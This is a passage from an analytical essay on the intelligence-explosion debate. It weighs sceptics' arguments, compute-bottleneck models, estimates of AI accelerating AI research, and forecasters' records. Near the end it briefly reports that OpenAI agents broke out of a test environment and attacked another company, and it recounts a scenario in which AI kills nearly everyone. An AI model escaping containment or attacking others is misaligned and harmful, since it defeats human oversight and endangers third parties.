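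Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on five tasks, including chess, Go and weather forecasting. In each, exponential growth in computing power led only to linear gains in performance. The board games are weaker evidence than they look, because a player's rating is already a logarithmic measure. Each additional 400 points makes the odds of winning ten times better, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Weather forecasting supports him better, because meteorologists can measure their errors in degrees.

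His best warning is a curve with r above 1 that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted to the history of world population in 1960. The curve fitted the past well and reached infinity in 2026, but birth rates fell, and the population is now a little over 8 billion. Anyone who measures r above 1 in AI research today will face the same doubt about how long it can last.

Thorstad thinks it "should be uncontroversial" that the singularity hypothesis is false. His arguments justify serious doubt that growth would keep accelerating through a thousandfold or million-fold gain. They are much weaker against a tenfold gain, which might still be enough to surpass human engineers.

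### Waiting for experiments

Pinker's objection would apply even if good ideas never ran out. In a 2019 essay, he wrote that people gain knowledge "by formulating explanations and testing them against reality", and that running an algorithm faster is no substitute. He accused forecasters of confusing AI with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle and can calculate the future from them. A real system has to learn about the world one subject at a time, no faster than events happen. If it takes five years to find out whether a cancer drug keeps patients alive, a cleverer chemist can choose a better drug but still has to wait five years for the result.

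Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues more generally that bottlenecks matter more than intelligence. His 2026 Korea Times column, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, uses the Manhattan Project as its main example. Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, and the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for 80%. The physicists clearly needed the plants, but the figures don't show that more intelligence would have been useless. Anyone who found a much cheaper way to separate uranium would have saved more than Los Alamos cost.

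Mukunda's other argument is better. Intelligence achieves most where feedback is fast and clear, as in programming and mathematics. People use it there first, so the remaining problems are those where it helps least. In the growth equation, r should therefore fall as AI improves. He notes that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in 2024, using the example of particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. It isn't clear that superintelligence would change that.

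Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts numbers on the objection. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. An agent's intelligence, β, is the chance that it picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful (this *r* has nothing to do with the exponent above), the chance that a test succeeds is

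β + (1 − β)*r*.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is useful. An ordinary agent with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time and a superintelligent one with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time, so the second makes discoveries 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses are, the superintelligent agent can never be more than nine times as fast (0.9/0.1). When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish, up from 9.4.

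The ceiling of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for β, which nobody has measured for a person. His agents also cannot invent a shorter test or run ten tests at once, which a clever scientist would try first. Still, the simulation gives a precise form to Pinker's point that good judgement avoids wasted experiments but does not remove the need to run the useful ones.

Luuk accepts that this obstacle is weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research is digital. Pinker's objection therefore counts more against the claim that superintelligence would quickly transform medicine than against the claim that AI could speed up its own development. It still applies to ideas about AI that only a large training run can test.

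### Too few chips

Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of limit in his reply to Chollet. He guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed up AI development only 50-fold, because they would still have to wait for their computers. Economists can study how much extra thinking helps when the number of chips stays the same.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose research depends equally on researchers and chips, and a laboratory gets 100 times as many researchers but no more chips. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double, and even an unlimited number of researchers could not more than double it.

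Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what this means for an explosion driven by software alone. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, the shortage of chips eventually holds back research, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

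One estimate of σ, which measures how easily computing and researchers can substitute for each other, uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If the companies responded by using far more computing per employee, the two are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which is high enough to allow an intelligence explosion.

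Their second model assumes that researchers need to run experiments close to the size of the largest current models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, so a company can buy more chips every year and still be unable to run more experiments. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

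A small change in the assumptions moves the answer from one extreme to the other, and Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which model is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had to assume, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training.

People can be a bottleneck too. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a job without limit but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a more general version. When AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, research capacity cannot exceed

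L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)),

however much computing power is available. L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which is below 1 here, now describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is close to 0 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about ten times what the people could do alone. If σ is 0.5, it is 100 times.

Sceptics can fairly say that research will not speed up without limit while any of its tasks still need humans. But progress at 100 times the current pace would be extraordinary, and Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to assume that something is harmless because it has a limit. The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At σ = 0.5, increasing AI's share of tasks from 90% to 99% raises the limit from 100 to 10,000 times the current pace, and there is no limit once AI does every task.

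### Is AI speeding up AI research?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is already strong enough. Tom Cunningham works at METR. His co-authors, who include Whitfill and Wu, are mostly university economists.

They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given quality takes less computing power to train. This largely avoids the problem of units, since half as much computing is half as much on any scale. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of staff and chips stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it corresponds to r above 1. It happens if the product of three numbers is more than 1:

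1. The growth in efficiency that a given growth in research effort produces. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they put this at 1.
2. The increase in research effort that more capable AI provides. This is the least certain of the three.
3. The increase in capability that greater efficiency provides. They put this at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

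For the product to exceed 1, the second number has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

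The product is then about 0.6, but the uncertainty is large enough to reverse the conclusion. The assumption that efficiency triples each year comes from a study of the first stage of training. They also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year over the whole training process. That figure would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the estimated 9% would be enough. But research effort may recently have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold.

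The 9% is also uncertain because it relies on people's impressions of their own work. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported about a fourfold gain for its staff with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code is not the same as more progress. If writing code takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

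Anthropic has tried to measure its research more directly. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company made these ratings with its own models, and no outsider has checked them. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. This is consistent with the 26% figure, because if Claude took over that share of the work and people spent the time saved on the rest, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

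METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in pace is more favourable to forecasters, and it comes from outside the company. But faster progress suggests that r is above 1 only if the other inputs stayed the same. Extra computing power did not cause the speed-up. However, staff numbers at leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year until at least 2025, so more people may account for some of the gain.

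Cunningham and colleagues also warn that a real acceleration might be only a "growth spurt". If two parts of training each account for half its cost and AI can improve only one of them, the cost can fall by at most half before it stops falling. They expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change worked, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with redesigning the model itself. AI might also become very good at this kind of optimization without improving much at other valuable work. Chalmers listed this weak correlation between abilities among the obstacles.

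The same paper describes a way to estimate AI's contribution from company budgets instead of engineers' impressions. If a company spends its money sensibly, the share of its research budget it spends running AI researchers reflects how much they contribute. Older estimates imply that one extra point on Epoch's index is roughly equivalent to running 15 to 35% more copies of a model. At the upper end, AI researchers would have to take up about half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold, and at the lower end even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share spent on AI researchers and think it is probably still low. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

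## Whose predictions have come true?

Nobody can yet measure that feedback loop well, so readers may instead trust whichever side has predicted better so far. A fair comparison has to check the same things for both sides: what somebody predicted, by what date they expected it, and what happened. Forecasters have a poor record on dates, and sceptics have one on what the next AI system will be unable to do.

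### Sixty years of dates

| Source | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine before 2000, more probably than not | Did not happen |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines that can do any human work by 1985 | Did not happen |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level intelligence in supercomputers by 2010 | The hardware came early, the intelligence did not come |
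| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity by 2045 | Open |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | A superhuman programmer in March 2027, superintelligence by the end of that year | Open, but behind schedule in 2025 |

Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations a second to match a human brain, and he extended the trend in computing power to predict that one would reach that speed by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 35 trillion in 2002, but in 2010 no computer was close to human-level intelligence. In 1998 Moravec had already moved his date to 2040, with machines far beyond us by 2050. Kurzweil relies on the same kind of trend, so he faces the same difficulty. Even if he is right about computing power, human-level intelligence may not arrive when he expects.

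Vinge gave a range of 25 years, which is easier to hit than a single date. He also wrote in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023, and it is hard to say whether he was right, because the only sure proof that people have the means is for somebody to create such an intelligence.

In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, the first of Kurzweil's predicted dates. Kurzweil bet that one would. Under their rules, each judge talks to each candidate for two hours, so the five-minute chats in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human don't settle the bet.

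In 2010, Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and called 86% of them correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong later asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and they judged fewer than half to be true. Some of that gap comes from vague predictions, which a generous reader can nearly always match to some product.

Chomsky complained, in the interview that Truthdig reported, that people were forever promising some new feat from computers within six months. Six months is an exaggeration, but people have repeatedly predicted that major advances were near. In 2012, Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third gave a date 15 to 25 years ahead. People made such predictions in the 1960s and were still making them in the 2000s.

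A missed date is weak evidence that the event will never come. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. When someone predicts superintelligence within two years, there is strong reason to doubt the date and somewhat less reason to doubt that superintelligence will arrive.

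### A forecast in monthly instalments

*AI 2027* gives a date for nearly everything it predicts. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and said they therefore chose one concrete story out of many possible ones. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly follow, and drew on about 25 war games.

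Kokotajlo had made an earlier forecast in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, in an essay that described each year up to 2026. He anticipated export controls on AI chips and models that reason step by step before they answer. He expected AI to master the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022. That is a respectable record for five years, though the essay stops well short of an intelligence explosion.

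In the later scenario, AI makes one company's research on algorithms 50% faster by early 2026. A superhuman programmer follows in March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI kills nearly everyone in mid-2030. Pinker begins his November reply to Alexander with that ending. He then points out that 2027, at that point about six weeks away, was the authors' "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

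The forecast's most likely year for AGI was 2027, and the deaths in the passage Pinker quotes come three years later. A hurried reader could mistake 2027 for the date of extinction.

The difference between a mode and a median also matters here. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and leaves 45% for later years or never. The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027, yet the forecast gives a 70% chance that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median, the point at which the total passes 50%, falls in 2029. If 2027 passes without AGI, that will count slightly against the forecast but won't refute it. However, *AI 2027* has the earlier date in its title, so it's reasonable for people to remember that date.

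The most detailed criticism came from a physicist who writes as titotal. In June 2025 he took apart the statistical model behind the timeline, which extrapolated the length of task that AI can complete. One version assumed that each doubling of that length would take 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then infinitely many of them fit into

4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

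The curve becomes infinite on the same date whether AI starts from tasks of one second or one hour, so AI's present ability has almost no effect on the forecast. This is a serious flaw in a model that is supposed to be based on that ability. The forecasters accepted some of titotal's points, and in December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one.

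Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then at Princeton, raised a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations are slow to change how they work. This is a strong argument against sudden change in hospitals and courts, but a weaker one against *AI 2027*, where the early acceleration happens inside a few AI companies that are eager to change.

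In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the predicted changes in various quantities with the actual ones. It found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, though its later figures were higher. One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a software test that OpenAI has since found to be faulty. The scenario had AI solving 85% of the test's problems by mid-2025, but the best published result that summer was about 75%.

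At 65% of the predicted pace, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer become 35, which moves that milestone to March 2028 and superintelligence to about the spring of 2029. These dates are only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. That had barely begun in the year measured, so the year's results cannot show whether it will happen.

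The authors graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, but they compared numbers, so a critic can repeat the calculation. It shows that they predicted progress about 50% faster than it was. A prediction in April 2025 that progress was about to stall would have been considerably less accurate.

### Trophies, Mabel and a raven

Sceptics have made their most checkable claims by pointing out models' mistakes. In January 2020 Marcus gave GPT-2 an unfinished arithmetic problem in which two trophies are on a table and someone adds another. GPT-2 gave the total as five.

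Two years later, the email exchange that led to Pinker's essay on AI concerned the same sort of failure. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker, Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes. Marcus thought GPT-3 made them because it lacked any real model of the world, which more text would not supply. Alexander was right about the trophies, since GPT-4 easily added one to two.

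In his open letter, Alexander writes that in 2019, 2022 and again in 2023, Pinker seemed to find it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. This is harsher than some of Pinker's own words justify. In his 2022 essay, Pinker admitted that networks like GPT-3 had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, and he expected gadgets to keep getting better. But he denied that this improvement led towards a general intelligence.

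Pinker's 2023 example is fair but limited. He told the *Harvard Gazette* that when someone asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon if she was alive at 9 a.m. and at 5 p.m., it replied that it didn't have enough information. He took this as a sign that it didn't grasp basic facts, such as that the dead stay dead. Later models answer such questions easily. If Pinker was right about the cause, these models have either learned the basic facts or can now answer without them.

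Alexander also quotes Pinker as saying, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Pinker was doubting the rate of progress, so progress alone doesn't refute the prediction. By METR's measure Pinker was wrong, because the time horizon of the best models doubled at least eight times in the three years after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, or about once every four and a half months. On Epoch's index, progress over the same period looks much closer to a straight line. Pinker did not name a measure, so the prediction can't be shown to be clearly wrong.

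Marcus has been more willing to make predictions, and his record is better than his opponents usually admit. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at about the level of GPT-4, price wars, no solution to the problem of models inventing facts, and either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. Nearly all of this was right, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. His prediction that there would be no massive advance is more debatable, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming builds on that technique.

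Marcus's bets cover longer periods. In 2022, after Elon Musk said he would be surprised if there were no AGI by 2029, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that AI would not manage at least three of five tasks by then. Musk never accepted. One task was to turn mathematicians' ordinary written proofs into a form a computer can check, and AI now seems to do a good deal of this. Another was to cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which still looks distant.

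Marcus also has an open bet with Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. If AI can do eight of ten harder tasks by the end of 2027, which is a year away, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. At those ten-to-one odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning.

Alexander's best-known bet was about AI image generators. In 2022 they were bad at putting the right things in the right places, which Marcus regarded as a basic weakness of the method. That June, Alexander bet a reader that within three years a generator would handle prompts such as a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its beak. He claimed victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers objected that the images weren't good enough. OpenAI's 2025 image model then met the terms before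 the deadline.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, has largely changed sides in this argument. In June 2022, he described in *The Economist* how he and a colleague had asked GPT-3 nonsensical questions. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. It also gave an answer when they asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless" because, in his view, GPT-3 was unaware that it didn't understand what it was saying.

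The questions showed what GPT-3 did by default, not all that it could do. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at OpenAI, had tried similar questions after starting the prompt with a few examples in which sensible questions were answered and silly ones got the reply "yo be real". GPT-3 then picked out many of the silly ones. It could often tell the difference, but its training had rewarded it for continuing the text, not for pointing out nonsense. A test on which a model makes mistakes therefore gives a lower limit on its ability, but sceptics have often treated the result as an upper limit.

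In a podcast interview in mid-2023, Hofstadter said that his core beliefs were collapsing and that he found this traumatic. He had thought that machines as intelligent as people were very far off, possibly hundreds of years away, and now feared that they would soon surpass us.

Hofstadter's reversal was less sudden than it sounds. According to Aaronson, he was already saying in 2022 that he was terrified of how powerful systems like GPT would become. Mitchell, his former student, describes him telling Google engineers much the same in 2014. He had mostly changed his mind about how soon such systems would arrive. In the summer of 2023, he also published an essay in *The Atlantic* that sharply criticized GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice.

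His change of mind deserves some weight, though it is no substitute for a measurement. He had spent decades arguing that thought depends on fluid analogies which mere pattern-matching could not produce, so he had good reason to resist the conclusion. But he gave no new argument for an intelligence explosion, and an impression can mislead in either direction.

### What the sceptics concede

In September 2026, according to IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He now counts AI agents without adequate constraints among the serious risks, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks. In March 2023, in a passage reproduced by Marginal Revolution, he had called discussions of AI as an existential threat "unmoored" from several fields of knowledge, including "real AI". He still thinks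 so about most of the catastrophe scenarios, and in his letter to Alexander he singled out the one in which a machine turns our bodies into paperclips.

Marcus has conceded less. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he maintains that forecasts of imminent AGI were "widely off the mark", and that they gave the companies free publicity by exaggerating what AI could do. He quotes with approval the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". This is too strong, since Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is an exception, and so, in large part, is the first year of *AI 2027*. A few months after Marcus's post, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company, the kind of event the doomers had warned about for years. Marcus has had no reason to retreat on AGI itself, since even most forecasters don't think it has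 arrived.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's lament about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which industry insiders are believed too readily and their critics are neglected. She has a point, because somebody who builds language models knows a lot about how they work but may know no more than anyone else about what 2030 will be like. A public record of predictions would be a better credential than a job at Anthropic, but critics would have to keep one too. Bender's central claim, that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, has no date attached and no test that her opponents accept.

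Sceptics have in effect made two kinds of prediction. The first is that a particular system cannot do a particular task. Such predictions are usually settled within a year or two, when a company releases the next model, and sceptics have often been wrong. The second is that there will be no intelligence explosion. That question is still open, and being wrong about particular tasks doesn't make sceptics wrong about it, since a model can learn to add trophies, and then to prove theorems, without setting off a runaway process.

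The years without an intelligence explosion don't settle the dispute either. If you are equally confident in a forecaster who thinks an explosion has a 10% chance of starting each year and a sceptic who thinks it has none, one year without an explosion should raise your confidence in the sceptic from 50% to about 53%, and ten years should raise it to about 74%. A single missed deadline is weak evidence unless the forecaster was very sure of it.

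The small bets still have some bearing on the large one. If a sceptic has repeatedly been wrong about what machines can't do, their assurance that machines can't do AI research is less credible than it was in 2020.

### How to score a probability

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", according to Robbins. He is close to right about a single unprecedented event, and if this one happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast. But forecasters who give probabilities for many smaller events can be judged by how often those events happen.

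The usual method is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. You write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract the probability that the forecaster gave, and square the result. Lower scores are better. Say that a sceptic gives some event a 5% chance and a forecaster gives it 60%:

| | Sceptic (5%) | Forecaster (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| It happens | (1 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.90 | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
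| It does not happen | (0 − 0.05)² = 0.0025 | (0 − 0.60)² = 0.36 |

Squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes most. The sceptic scores extremely well if nothing happens and terribly if something does, while the forecaster's score varies less. Over many events whose real chance was 30%, the sceptic would narrowly win, averaging about 0.27 to the forecaster's 0.30. The two break even when the real chance is 32.5%, halfway between their estimates. Nobody can improve their expected score by stating a probability they don't believe.

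Several people left usable numerical forecasts for one event. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, had asked about this in a 2022 tournament. The entrants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding results in earlier tournaments. Around the same time, Yudkowsky discussed a bet on it with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress.

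| Who | Chance given to AI gold by the end of 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| AI experts in the tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | at least 16% | 0.71 or less |

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, better than any of theirs. Yudkowsky scored best among them, but he too thought that it probably wouldn't happen. One event can't establish who is the better forecaster, and a mathematics competition is very different from an intelligence explosion. Still, the result counts somewhat against the view that only people with a taste for science fiction overestimate AI, because everybody underestimated it here, and the group with the best general forecasting record underestimated it most.

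### What the panels say now

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a panel that the institute surveyed in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Yet the institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

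The two findings are compatible, mainly because the panel's definition of AGI is so demanding: the system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mostly non-physical. A model can therefore improve quickly on benchmarks and still fall short of AGI because of a single occupation. The 2050 figure is also conditional. Multiplying 80% by a half gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the panel is more sceptical than the headline date suggests. But if its members have predicted dates that were too late for the things that can already be checked, there is a fair chance that their date for AGI is too late as well.

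Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In late July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second. The first requires a single system to pass several tests, including a difficult old video game. The second adds a long Turing test and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. Neither requires a system that beats the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and architects, so the 18-year gap between the experts' median and Metaculus's is partly due to the different questions, and probably also partly due to who chooses to forecast AI.

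Wording can matter even more than that. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should hardly be later than the first. The 69-year gap suggests that many of these experts had no settled view and formed an answer when asked.

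The same team surveyed 1,580 researchers in 2024. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses the results to show that worry about AI is common among academics with no company to promote. More than half of the researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. This is good evidence that they are sincere, but it doesn't help us judge predicted dates.

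Few surveys have asked about the intelligence explosion itself. An earlier one asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015 whether the argument for an explosion was broadly correct. At the time, the best language models could barely stay on one subject for a paragraph. Of the respondents, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% called the chances about even, and 50% sided with the sceptics, calling it unlikely or quite unlikely.
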